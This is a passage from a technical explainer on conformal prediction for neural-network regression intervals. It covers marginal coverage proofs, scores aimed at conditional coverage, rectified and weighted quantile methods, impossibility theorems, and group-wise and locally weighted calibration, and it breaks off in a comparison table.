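At α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 7.9. If the network predicts 125 for a new patient, the interval runs from 117.1 to 132.9.

### Why the coverage is guaranteed

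If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the outcome exactly when that error is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

*Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the general proof for a fixed trained network. The new score has rank at most k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not needlessly long for the chosen score. The proof does not assume that the network is accurate. A poor network has larger errors on the calibration set and therefore gets longer intervals.

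The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new example. With 20 calibration patients, a new error would be at or below the 18th smallest error with probability 18/21, or 86%, even though 18 is 90% of 20. The formula gives k = 19 instead, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Exchangeability may fail if the calibration set comes from one hospital and the new patient from another, or if measurements drift over time. Training examples cannot serve as calibration examples, because the network's errors on them are too small.

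### Coverage with one calibration set

The guaranteed 90% is an average over calibration sets, and a user has only one. Some sets contain mostly small errors and lead to short intervals. Plassier and colleagues derive an exact formula for the resulting variation in coverage when the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties. Let G be the distribution function of the score over the whole population. Applying G to the calibration scores turns them into n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is G(T), the k-th smallest of these draws, which has the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is m = k/(n + 1) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2).

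With 19 patients, coverage therefore follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and coverage has an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 calibration examples, k is 901, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), and the standard deviation is 0.95 points. About 95% of calibration sets of this size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Halving the standard deviation would take about 4,000 examples.

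### When one threshold works at every input

So far the guarantee is only marginal. To see what it would take to get conditional coverage, write G(t|x) for the probability that the score is at most t when the input is x. With threshold T, the coverage at x is

P(S(x, Y) ≤ T | X = x) = G(T|x).

Marginal coverage is the average of G(T|x) over the inputs. If the score has the same distribution at every input, G(T|x) does not depend on x, so it equals its average everywhere. The guarantee of 1 − α for the average then holds at each input. For any conformity score, how far coverage at an input can differ from the average therefore depends on how much the score's distribution varies with x.

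*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) proves this for any division of the inputs into classes. The theorem also requires the calibration set to be independent of the new input's class. Independent draws meet this condition, but exchangeable draws may not.

A weaker condition is enough when the calibration set is very large. T is then close to the 1 − α quantile of the score, so only that one quantile has to be the same at every input. With less data, T is somewhat too high or too low, and the resulting error in coverage can differ between inputs.

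The absolute error fails even the weaker condition when the noise level varies with the input. In the earlier example with a quiet half (standard deviation 1) and a noisy half (standard deviation 3), it produces the constant band, which covers only 80% of outcomes on the noisy half. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Distributional conformal prediction*, found a larger gap in daily stock returns, where nominal 90% intervals built from errors around the mean covered only about 50% of returns when the market was most volatile.

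### Dividing the error by an estimated spread

An obvious remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of the spread at its input:

S(x, y) = |y − μ̂(x)| / σ̂(x).

The interval is then μ̂(x) ± T σ̂(x). A mean-variance network supplies both functions. Calibration replaces the factor of 1.64, which assumes normal noise, with T, computed from the held-out errors.

Dewolf and colleagues show when this works. Suppose the outcome is μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε has the same distribution at every input. If the network's mean and spread are right, the score is |ε|, whose distribution does not depend on x. The noise can have any shape, including a skewed one. Some errors in the estimates are also harmless. If σ̂ is half the true spread at every input, the scores and T double, so the intervals stay the same. An error in the mean is harmless if it is the same multiple of the spread everywhere.

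Uneven errors in σ̂ do more damage to conditional coverage. Dewolf and colleagues added random noise to the true standard deviations in a simulation, and with enough noise the intervals lost their conditional coverage. They also found that most of the methods they tried overestimated the spread where noise was low, often making it as large as where noise was high. In the example with two halves, suppose the network estimates a standard deviation of 2 on the quiet half, where the truth is 1, and correctly estimates 3 on the noisy half. Calibration then gives T = 1.31, so the noisy half gets ±3.9 instead of ±4.93 and its coverage falls to 81%. The noisy half is under-covered despite its correct estimate because the small scores from the quiet half lower the shared threshold.

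The score can also fail because the noise varies in shape. Suppose the noise is normal on half of the inputs and exponential (shifted to have mean zero) on the other half, with the same standard deviation. Even with exact means and spreads, a single threshold gives 88% coverage for the normal noise and 92% for the exponential. This error is much smaller than the errors from unequal spread, though it would grow if the shapes differed more.

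### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a model that estimates the two ends of the interval, l̂(x) and û(x), with the pinball loss. Their score is

S(x, y) = max( l̂(x) − y, y − û(x) ).

It is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside. For an estimated interval from 118 to 131, an outcome of 134 has a score of 3, and an outcome of 120 has a score of −2. The corrected interval is

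[ l̂(x) − T, û(x) + T ].

If the original intervals cover too few calibration outcomes, T is positive and every interval grows by T at each end. If they cover too many, T is negative and the intervals shrink.

Because the score uses both ends, the interval does not have to be symmetric around a predicted mean. Romano and colleagues illustrate the benefit on simulated data with heteroscedastic noise and outliers, using random forests instead of neural networks. Their intervals had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for intervals based on the absolute error and 2.86 for those based on the error divided by an estimated spread. All three methods covered 91% to 92% of the outcomes. Their intervals also tended to be shorter than those of competing methods in experiments that applied several models, including neural networks, to eleven real data sets.

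The guarantee covers only the total probability of a miss, so most misses could be on one side of the interval. For users who care about each side separately, Romano and colleagues offer a version with two thresholds, one for errors at the lower end and one for errors at the upper end.

If l̂ and û are the true quantiles, the score is at most zero with probability 90% at every input. The rest of the score's distribution still varies from input to input, because scores are more spread out where the noise is larger. Conformalized quantile regression therefore meets only the weaker condition, and only if the network has learned the quantiles well. If it hasn't, widening every interval by the same amount may be the wrong correction. Suppose the network's intervals are 20% too short on both halves of the example, at ±1.32 and ±3.95. Calibration adds 0.53 to each end of both intervals, which raises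 coverage to 94% on the quiet half but only 86% on the noisy half.

Another score, described by Plassier and colleagues, divides the outcome's distance from the middle of the estimated interval by the interval's length. Calibration then multiplies the intervals by a common factor, which would correct the 20% shortfall exactly. But scaling is not always better in practice. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* tested the method of Romano and colleagues against that of Kivaranovic and colleagues, who adjust a quantile network with a different score. The method of Romano and colleagues typically gave shorter intervals on limited data.

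### Scores on a probability scale

A network that estimates the whole conditional distribution allows a score that is free of the outcome's units. Chernozhukov and colleagues use

S(x, y) = |F̂(y|x) − ½|,

where F̂ is the estimated distribution function. If F̂ is correct and the outcome is continuous, F̂(Y|x) is uniform between 0 and 1 at every x. The score's distribution is then the same at every input whatever the shape of the noise, so this score satisfies the stronger condition even when normal noise at one input gives way to exponential noise at another.

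The interval runs from the ½ − T quantile of the estimated distribution to its ½ + T quantile. With a perfect network and a large calibration set, T is 0.45, which gives the 5% and 95% quantiles. If the network is overconfident, T might be 0.48, and the interval then uses the 2% and 98% quantiles. Calibration determines which quantiles to use, and the network's estimated distribution determines how far apart they are at each input.

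Chernozhukov and colleagues first describe a version that needs no separate calibration set. It adds each candidate outcome to the data and re-estimates the distribution. A network would need retraining for every candidate, so they also give a split version that estimates the distribution once. On the stock returns, their intervals covered close to 90% of returns at all levels of volatility. They also adjust the score to produce the shortest interval instead of the equal-tailed one, which shortened the intervals on skewed wage data.

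The method can produce uninformative intervals when a network puts almost no probability where outcomes fall. For example, a network with bins gives F̂ = 0 below its range and F̂ = 1 above it, so any outcome outside the range has the maximum score of ½. If more than about 10% of the calibration outcomes fall outside, T is ½ and the interval is the whole number line, which still satisfies the guarantee.

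Other scores can go through the same transformation. *ReCIRC* (2026) replaces any score S with G(S(x, y)|x), where G is the conditional distribution function of S given x. The result is again uniform at every input if the estimate of G is right. *ReCIRC* cites HPD-split, a method developed by Izbicki and colleagues, as an example.

The transformation matters, for example, when the starting score is minus the estimated density, so that rare outcomes have large scores. A single threshold on this score cuts off every distribution at the same density. In the example with two halves, this produces the rule with the smallest average length, which under-covers the noisy half. The transformation replaces the score with a density rank, which is the probability of drawing an outcome at least as dense as y at the same input. A single threshold on this rank gives each input its own highest-density region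 with the same coverage.

The table compares four scores on the example with two halves, assuming exact means, normal noise and a very large calibration set. It gives the coverage on the quiet half and then the noisy half for two kinds of mistake in the estimated spread.

| Score | Spread 20% too small everywhere | Spread doubled on the quiet half only |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | almost 100% and 80% | almost 100% and 80% |
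| Error divided by estimated spread | 90% and 90% | 99% and 81% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 94% and 86% | 98% and 82% |
| Estimated distribution function | 90% and 90% | 99% and 81% |

The intervals built from each of these scores have 90% marginal coverage. Calibrating with a single threshold can correct an error that affects all inputs alike, but it can't correct one confined to the low-noise half of the inputs, whichever of these scores is used.

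### Learning how the score's quantile varies

Held-out data can also show where the scores are too large or too small. Plassier and colleagues developed rectified conformal prediction for this purpose. They split the calibration set in two. On one part, they train a second model with the pinball loss to predict q(x), the 1 − α quantile of the score at input x. On the other part, they compute a rectified score, either

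S(x, y) − q̂(x) or S(x, y) / q̂(x),

and apply the usual procedure to it. If q̂ is exact, the 1 − α quantile of the rectified score is 0 at every input in the first case and 1 in the second, so the weaker condition holds. If q̂ is wrong, marginal coverage is still guaranteed, because the rectified score is just another conformity score.

Suppose the score is the absolute error, the network predicts a blood pressure of 125 for a patient, and the second model predicts that 90% of errors for such patients are below 5. If calibrating the differences gives T = 0.4, the interval is 125 ± 5.4. The method requires estimating only one quantile of the score, not the whole distribution of the outcome. It also works with a network that someone else trained. But the original score still determines the shape of the intervals. With the absolute error, they are always symmetric around the prediction, which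 makes them too long for skewed outcomes.

The accuracy of q̂ determines how close the method comes to conditional coverage. In a simulation with one input and a known mean, Plassier and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the true quantile. Coverage in the worst tenth of the inputs was 90% with the true quantile, 84% when noise made up a third of the mixture, 75% at two thirds, and 59% with noise alone.

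They then tested the method on twelve real data sets in which each outcome consists of at least two numbers. They reserved 2,048 examples for calibration and used half of them to train a small network for q̂. One of the original scores was minus the logarithm of the estimated density, which has the drawback of using the same density cutoff for every input. With this score, coverage in the worst slab averaged 79% for a target of 90%, and rectifying the score raised the average to 88%. Coverage improved on eleven data sets and stayed the same on one. The rectified regions were larger on average but had a smaller median size on most of the data sets, because the method greatly enlarged the regions at the hardest inputs and shrank them at typical ones.

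Using half of the calibration set to learn q̂ leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold. Plassier and colleagues also tried learning q̂ from the training data. They split the data into ten parts and scored each part with a network trained on the other nine. This improved worst-slab coverage on most data sets, but it requires training ten extra networks.

### Why the pinball loss has the wrong weights

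Chen and Li keep the rectified score and change the loss that trains q̂. Two approximations show why the plain pinball loss gives too little weight to inputs where scores are concentrated near the quantile.

Let e = q̂(x) − q(x) be the error in the quantile, and let g(x) be the density of the score at the true quantile. The density is the slope of the score's distribution function, so before the final calibration step the coverage at x is about 1 − α + g(x)e. The squared error in coverage is therefore about

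g(x)² e².

The average pinball loss, for its part, changes at a rate equal to the current coverage minus the target. At a distance z from the true quantile, that rate is about g(x)z. Adding it up from z = 0 to z = e gives the extra loss,

½ g(x) e².

The extra loss is thus proportional to the density g(x), while the squared coverage error is proportional to g(x)². Multiplying the loss at each input by g(x) makes the extra loss ½ g(x)² e², which is half the squared coverage error. Minimising the weighted loss therefore minimises the average squared coverage error, as long as e is small enough for the approximations to hold.

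At each input, the true quantile minimises the loss for any positive weight, so the weights do not change the best possible answer. With limited data or a limited network, however, q̂ cannot be right everywhere, and the weights determine where it should be most accurate. In the example with two halves, the weights are three times as large on the quiet half, where a small error changes coverage more.

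### A network with three outputs

The true density g(x) is unknown, and Chen and Li avoid estimating the whole distribution of the score. The slope of the quantile with respect to its level is 1/g(x), so two nearby quantiles are enough to approximate the density:

ĝ(x) = 2δ / (q̂₊(x) − q̂₋(x)),

where q̂₊ and q̂₋ are the estimated quantiles at levels 1 − α + δ and 1 − α − δ. Their default is δ = 0.02, which means the 88% and 92% quantiles for a 90% target. For the absolute error under normal noise with standard deviation 1, these quantiles are 1.55 and 1.75. The formula gives a density of 0.20, close to the true value of 0.21.

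Their network has two shared hidden layers and three outputs. One output is the main quantile q̂. The other two are the gaps up to q̂₊ and down to q̂₋, which pass through the same function that Madrid Padilla and colleagues use to prevent crossing, so the weights cannot be negative. Chen and Li divide the calibration set into three parts:

1. On the first 40%, they train all three outputs with the plain pinball loss.
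2. On the next 40%, they freeze the shared layers and train the main output further with the weighted loss.
3. On the last 20%, they compute the scores minus q̂(x) and set the threshold T in the usual way.

The first step brings q̂ close enough to the true quantile for the approximations to be useful. The weights can still be unstable because computing them involves dividing by a small gap. If the estimate of the 88% quantile in the example above were 0.05 too high and the estimate of the 92% quantile 0.05 too low, the weight would double. Chen and Li therefore cap each weight at five times the average and train on an equal mixture of the weighted and the plain loss.

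They prove a bound on the extra weighted loss, but it shrinks more slowly with additional data than the bound for plain quantile regression, because the weights must also be estimated. They argue for the method based on its performance with limited data.

The threshold in the third step also shifts coverage by different amounts at different inputs. Plassier and colleagues construct an example in which the shortfall in coverage at one input shrinks only as 1/√n, even though q̂ is exact. Chen and Li, however, treat the effect as exponentially small in the number of examples, citing the same paper. In the smallest of Chen and Li's experiments, the last 20% of the calibration data contains about 480 examples, so random error in the threshold alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

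### Results on eight data sets

Chen and Li tested their method on eight data sets with 12,000 to 69,000 examples, using 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They repeated each experiment 20 times. Three data sets have a single outcome (bike rentals, diamond prices and the critical temperatures of superconductors), and the others have 2 to 49. When a data set has several outcomes, the score is the largest absolute error among them. The table gives the average worst-slab coverage, and the target is 90%. "Weighted" is the method without the cap and the mixture, and "stabilised" is the method with both.

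| Data set | Absolute error | Conformalized quantile regression | Rectified | Weighted | Weighted, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 81.3% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| Diamond prices | 64.8% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Gas turbine emissions | 81.9% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Naval propulsion | 54.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| Graphics-chip run times | 74.4% | 83.9% | 86.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
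| Superconductors | 77.1% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Video transcoding | 68.0% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Wave energy | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 87.2% |

Replacing the absolute error with any score that adapts to the input gives by far the largest improvement. The stabilised method improves on plain rectification by a further 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain on bike rentals is negligible, since results varied by about 2.5 points between repetitions. On gas turbine emissions, the other adaptive methods were already within 2.5 points of the target, which left little to gain. On superconductors, the stabilised method was only 0.7 points better than conformalized quantile regression, and the two were almost equal on a measure of how well a classifier can predict the misses from the inputs. On naval propulsion, the stabilised method was 3.2 points better than plain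 rectification but still almost 7 points short of the target.

Chen and Li also grouped the test inputs into ten clusters and computed the root-mean-square difference between the clusters' coverage and 90%. Compared with plain rectification, this difference fell from 3.6 to 2.0 percentage points on diamond prices and from 5.5 to 3.5 on wave energy, but only from 3.2 to 2.8 on bike rentals. Each bike-rental cluster has only about 350 test examples, so sampling noise would produce a difference of about 1.6 points even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every cluster.

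Stabilisation accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, the weighted method had lower worst-slab coverage than plain rectification on bike rentals and wave energy, and a slightly larger squared coverage error on superconductors. A network that Chen and Li trained with three outputs but no weighted loss did about as well as plain rectification, so the extra outputs alone do not explain the improvement. They did not report a version that trains the main output further on the second part of the data with the plain loss, so some of the gain could come from the additional training.

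The stabilised regions achieved their better coverage with almost no extra length. Judged by the average logarithm of their size, they were within about 2.5% of the plain rectified regions per outcome on every data set, and shorter on three. Conformalized quantile regression gave smaller regions than the stabilised method on five of the eight data sets. The largest difference was on video transcoding, where its regions were less than half as long per outcome, though its worst-slab coverage was 5.8 points lower. One likely reason for its smaller regions is that it estimates separate ends for each outcome, while the absolute-error score gives all outcomes of an example the same symmetric width, however accurately the score's quantile is learned.

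## Can any method guarantee coverage at every input?

Learning how the score varies brings coverage closer to the target at difficult inputs, but the guarantee is still marginal. No refinement can turn it into a useful guarantee at every input. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman proved something similar in 2014. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result as follows. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. ("Almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.) If the inputs include a continuous measurement, such as a patient's exact weight, every input has zero probability.

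### Why more data do not help

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that compares the true population with an altered one so similar that a sample would almost never show the difference. They choose an input x and any outcome y, however implausible, such as a blood pressure of 10,000. In the altered population, a small share ε of patients have exactly the input x and the outcome y, and the rest are as before.

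1. In the altered population, x occurs with positive probability, and its outcome is always y. The method must have coverage there too, so its interval at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α.
2. A sample of n patients includes one of the added patients with probability at most nε. Without one, it is an ordinary sample from the true population. Moving to the true population therefore lowers the probability in step 1 by at most nε.
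3. In the true population, the interval at x thus contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. This holds for every positive ε, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 patients and an ε of one in a million, the interval for an ordinary patient must include the value 10,000 in at least 89.9% of samples. The same bound holds for every other value of y, and Angelopoulos and colleagues deduce that the interval has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. A user could get 90% coverage at every input without any data, by returning the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

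A larger sample doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller ε. The infinite intervals also appear when the true distribution is smooth, because samples from smooth and strange distributions can look the same. A valid method therefore can't give very long intervals only for the strange ones.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, reach the same conclusion by treating a prediction set as the outcomes that a statistical test does not reject. They change the distribution of the outcome only at the input x. Since x has zero probability, the n examples have the same distribution as before, and no test can detect the change. The change still matters because this version requires coverage at every possible input, without exception. The argument also applies to outcomes with a limited range, for which the expected length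 is at least 1 − α times the range. If blood pressure can only lie between 50 and 250, a 90% interval must have an expected length of at least 180.

The theorem depends on continuous inputs and on making no assumptions about the distribution. If the input takes only a few values, a researcher can calibrate separately at each one and guarantee coverage at all of them. Assumptions about the distribution can also guarantee coverage at every input. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exactly 90% coverage at every input, even in small samples, if the mean is linear and the noise is normal with constant spread.

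### Coverage in every large region

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every region of inputs with probability at least δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every subgroup containing at least 5% of the patients would need at least 90% coverage.

A method can meet this requirement by targeting marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all the misses fell in one region containing 5% of patients, the miss rate there would be 10%. The interval becomes 1.71 times as long for normal noise with constant spread (±2.81 standard deviations instead of ±1.64) and 2.3 times as long for Laplace noise. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration examples to give a finite interval at this level.

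This looks like a crude solution, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing beats it. Write L(1 − a) for the smallest average length of any rule with marginal coverage 1 − a, chosen by someone who knows the true distribution. If the inputs are continuous, every method that meets the requirement for all distributions has an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ).

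Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length of the best 99.5% interval. Smaller values of c correspond to a longer interval but returning the empty set for some randomly chosen patients. With normal noise of constant spread, this does not reduce the average length, so the bound is the length of the ±2.81 interval.

The key step in the proof extends the guarantee from regions of inputs to sets of input-outcome pairs. With continuous inputs, no two patients in the data are exactly alike, so a researcher cannot rule out a population in which the input determines the outcome. In that population, the 5% of patients with the most extreme outcomes would form a region of inputs, so the method must cover at least 90% of them, even though a short interval would miss these patients in the true population.

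The requirement becomes achievable if the researcher limits the regions in advance, for example to balls around a point, which represent patients similar to a given one. Barber and colleagues propose a method that computes a conformal threshold for every allowed region that contains x and at least about a fraction δ of the calibration examples, then uses the largest threshold. The guarantee then holds for every allowed region that has probability at least δ.

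How much wider the intervals must be depends on how varied the regions are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the regions can separate in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1. Barber and colleagues show that the intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n. With 11 inputs, balls have a VC dimension of 12, and for δ = 0.05, δn/log²n does not reach 12 until n is about 25,000, though the theorem leaves the constants unspecified. They also prove that if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2 for almost every choice of points, no method can improve on the 99.5% interval if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. Even for simple regions, finding the largest threshold may take too much computation.

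### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest useful guarantee is for a fixed list of groups that do not overlap, such as age bands. The researcher runs split conformal prediction separately in each group, using only the calibration examples from that group. If group k consists of the inputs in the set Bₖ, then

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ Bₖ) ≥ 1 − α for every k.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any exchangeable data. The researcher may use the training data, but not the calibration data, to choose the groups.

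Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves fewer calibration examples for each threshold. Every group needs at least nine examples for a finite 90% interval. With 1,000 calibration patients in 20 equal groups, each threshold is computed from 50 patients. Coverage in a group then has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with 0.95 points for a single threshold computed from all 1,000.

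The guarantee also holds only on average within each group. In the example with a quiet half and a noisy half, calibrating the halves separately would give the correct conditional intervals. But if the groups are men and women, each with equal numbers of quiet and noisy patients, both groups get the constant band, and noisy patients of either sex have only 80% coverage.

### Coverage under a class of weights

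Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the guarantee to overlapping groups and to other ways of weighting patients. They start from an equivalent definition of conditional coverage. Let V again be the coverage indicator. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[ f(X) · (V − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f for which the average exists. This is called a moment condition. The function f sets how much each input counts in the average. If f is 1 everywhere, the condition is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage in that group. Functions concentrated on smaller and smaller regions bring the condition closer to coverage at a single input.

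Since no method can usefully satisfy the condition for all functions, Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class. A non-negative f can also be interpreted as a covariate shift, in which inputs with a large f(x) become more common while the distribution of the outcome at each input stays the same. For example, if f(x) is proportional to age, the condition ensures 90% coverage in a population where the ratio of 80-year-olds to 40-year-olds is twice that in the calibration data. The same intervals must achieve 90% coverage under every such shift in the class.

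The method replaces the constant conformal threshold with a function h(x), a weighted sum of d chosen functions φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x), and fits the weights with the pinball loss at level 1 − α. Changing the weight on φⱼ changes the threshold at x in proportion to φⱼ(x). As shown earlier, the average pinball loss at an input changes at a rate equal to the current coverage minus the target. At the minimum, therefore,

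E[ φⱼ(X) · (coverage at X − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every j,

which is the moment condition for φⱼ. It then holds for every weighted sum of the chosen functions as well.

With a finite calibration set, the minimum balances the calibration examples but not necessarily the new one. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new example in the fit. For each candidate outcome y, they add its score to the calibration scores, refit h, and keep y if its score is at most h(x). For m groups, which may overlap, coverage in a group with a share w of the population is at least 1 − α and at most

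1 − α + m/((n + 1)w).

With 20 groups and 1,000 calibration examples, coverage in a group containing half the population lies between 90% and 94%. For a group containing a tenth of the population, the upper bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit over-coverage. With 10,000 calibration examples, the upper bound for that smaller group falls to 92%. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but two runs can return different intervals for the same patient.

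Exact coverage is impossible for richer classes, such as all smooth functions of a certain kind, so Gibbs and colleagues instead estimate their intervals' coverage under each shift. In a simulation with one input, the estimates closely matched the actual coverage. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups and shifts that depend on the outcome as well as the input. For m such groups, its bound on the coverage error has a leading term proportional to √(m/n)/w, where w is the group's share of the population.

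### Fitting the threshold only once

Refitting h for each new patient takes a lot of computation. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) instead studies fitting h once on the calibration scores and using it for all new inputs. Earlier researchers had proposed this for groups, but their guarantees required the distribution of the scores to be smooth.

Duchi's guarantees need no such assumption, and they apply to the calibration set the user actually has. With high probability over calibration sets, the miss rate in every group exceeds α by at most about

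c · √( α · d · log n / (w·n) ),

where c is an unspecified constant, d is the number of groups, and w is the share of the population in the group. Smaller terms are left out. The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues, by contrast, averages over calibration sets. Such an average can hide a great deal. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial conformity score for which a method that refits with the new example has zero coverage on nearly a share α of data sets, even though its marginal coverage is at least 1 − α.

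Duchi's rate is the best possible in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. He cites a theorem by Areces and colleagues showing that any method with a fitted threshold of this kind has, for some distribution, a weighted coverage error of at least a constant times √(dα(1 − α)/n), with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. With d = 20 functions, n = 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the square root is 4.2 percentage points, and 4,000 examples would halve it.

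The shortcut tends to under-cover, as quantile networks do when trained on limited data. Duchi expects its bias to be proportional to √(d/n), compared with an error of at most order d/n when the fit includes the new example. In an image classification test with ten fitted functions and 10,000 calibration images, both methods had coverage close to 90% on various fifths of the test images, while coverage with a constant threshold varied much more. Overall, the shortcut slightly under-covered and the full method slightly over-covered, but the shortcut was about 8,000 times as fast.

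A researcher can restore marginal coverage by holding back some calibration data and adding a constant to h, as in rectified conformal prediction. Duchi points out that this step alone does not give any approximate conditional guarantee. Correcting the bias while keeping the speed remains an open problem.

### Giving nearby examples more weight

Another approach is to calibrate each interval mainly on similar patients. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are and falls towards zero as they move apart. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) fixes a centre x₀ and weights each calibration score by K(Xᵢ, x₀). The resulting band has guaranteed coverage for a new patient drawn at random from near x₀, where closer inputs are more likely to be drawn. The guarantee is exact for any distribution, but it applies to only one centre, and the researcher has to recompute the band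 for another.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2021), in *Locally Valid and Discriminative Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning Models*, adapt local weighting to deep networks. Their method, LVD, removes the last layer of a trained network and uses the remaining layers to turn each input into a list of features f(x). It then learns a matrix A and measures similarity by

K(x, x′) = exp( −‖A(f(x) − f(x′))‖² ).

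Lin and colleagues train A by predicting each training outcome from the others, weighted by similarity, and minimising the squared error. For a new input x, they weight each calibration error by its input's similarity to x, add an infinite error with weight K(x, x) = 1, and take the weighted 90% quantile as the half-width of the interval.

Suppose 12 calibration patients have a similarity of 0.8 to the new patient, and another 40 have a similarity of 0.05. The weights, including the 1 for the infinite error, add up to 12.6. The infinite error has 7.9% of the total weight, so the other errors above the threshold can have at most 2.1%. Each of the 12 similar patients has 6.3%, so none of their errors can be above the threshold, and the half-width is at least the largest of those 12 errors. If the similarities of all the calibration patients add up to less than 9, the interval is infinite. Lin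 and colleagues regard this as desirable where data are scarce.

Their theorem cannot be true in general as written. It states that if a second patient is drawn from the neighbourhood of x, that patient's outcome falls in the interval at x with probability at least 1 − α. With no noise and a perfect network, all calibration errors are zero. Given enough data, the interval at x is then a single point, and it misses any neighbour with a different outcome. The guarantee does make sense for an interval of the same width around the neighbour's own prediction.

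Another weakness of the learned similarity for conditional coverage is that Lin and colleagues train it to predict the outcome rather than its spread. The kernel may assign high similarity to two patients with the same expected blood pressure but very different noise, which would give them intervals of similar width.

Centring the weights on the new patient also loses the marginal guarantee. Hore and Barber restore it by randomly drawing a point X̃ near the new input, with probabilities given by the kernel, and centring the weights on X̃ instead. The patients who could have led to a particular X̃ have inputs that follow the population distribution weighted by similarity to X̃. The weights correct for exactly this shift, so coverage is at least 1 − α given X̃, and averaging over X̃ gives marginal coverage.

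Lee and Ren (2025) object in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* that coverage given a randomly perturbed input is hard to interpret. A patient wants to know the coverage at their own input, and Hore and Barber's results that come closer to this are only approximate. The interval also changes with the random draw.

Lee and Ren instead control how unevenly the misses are distributed. They treat the miss rate in different neighbourhoods as a function and limit its size, for instance its root mean square, to α. This guarantee is exact in finite samples and requires no assumptions about the distribution. If the two halves in the earlier example are the neighbourhoods, the constant band has miss rates of almost 0% and 20%, with an average of 10% but a root mean square of 14%. Lowering the root mean square to 10% would require widening the constant band from ±3.85 to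 ±4.4. Coverage on the noisy half would rise from 80% to 86%, but the intervals would be 15% longer and marginal coverage would rise from 90% to 93%.

### Smooth distributions and large samples

Local weighting can approach true conditional coverage if the distribution of the outcome changes gradually with the input, because the scores of calibration examples near x then have nearly the same distribution as the score at x. As the calibration set grows, the researcher can shrink the neighbourhood around x while still increasing the number of examples in it, and coverage at x converges to 1 − α.

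*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a rate for this. With a well-chosen neighbourhood size, the error in coverage at a given input shrinks in proportion to

(log n / n)^(s/(2s + d)),

where d is the number of inputs and s measures smoothness. Ignoring the logarithm, at s = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data with one input and 180 times as much with eleven.

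This happens because the number of neighbours falls quickly as inputs are added. Suppose 10,000 calibration examples are spread evenly, and a neighbour must differ from the patient by no more than a tenth of the range on every input. A patient in the middle of the data has about 2,000 neighbours with one input, 400 with two and 80 with three. With five inputs there are about 3, too few for a finite 90% interval. Measuring distance on a network's features can reduce the number of dimensions, but the features must preserve the differences in noise.

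### One framework for these methods

*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) writes most of these methods in one form. An outcome belongs to the prediction set if its score is at most a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. The methods differ in the score and the weights.

| Method | Score | Weights | Marginal guarantee |
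|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, including conformalized quantile regression | Fixed before calibration | Equal | Yes |
| Local weighting | Fixed before calibration | Similarity to the new input | No |
| Randomised localisation (Hore and Barber) | Fixed before calibration | Similarity to a random point nearby | Yes |
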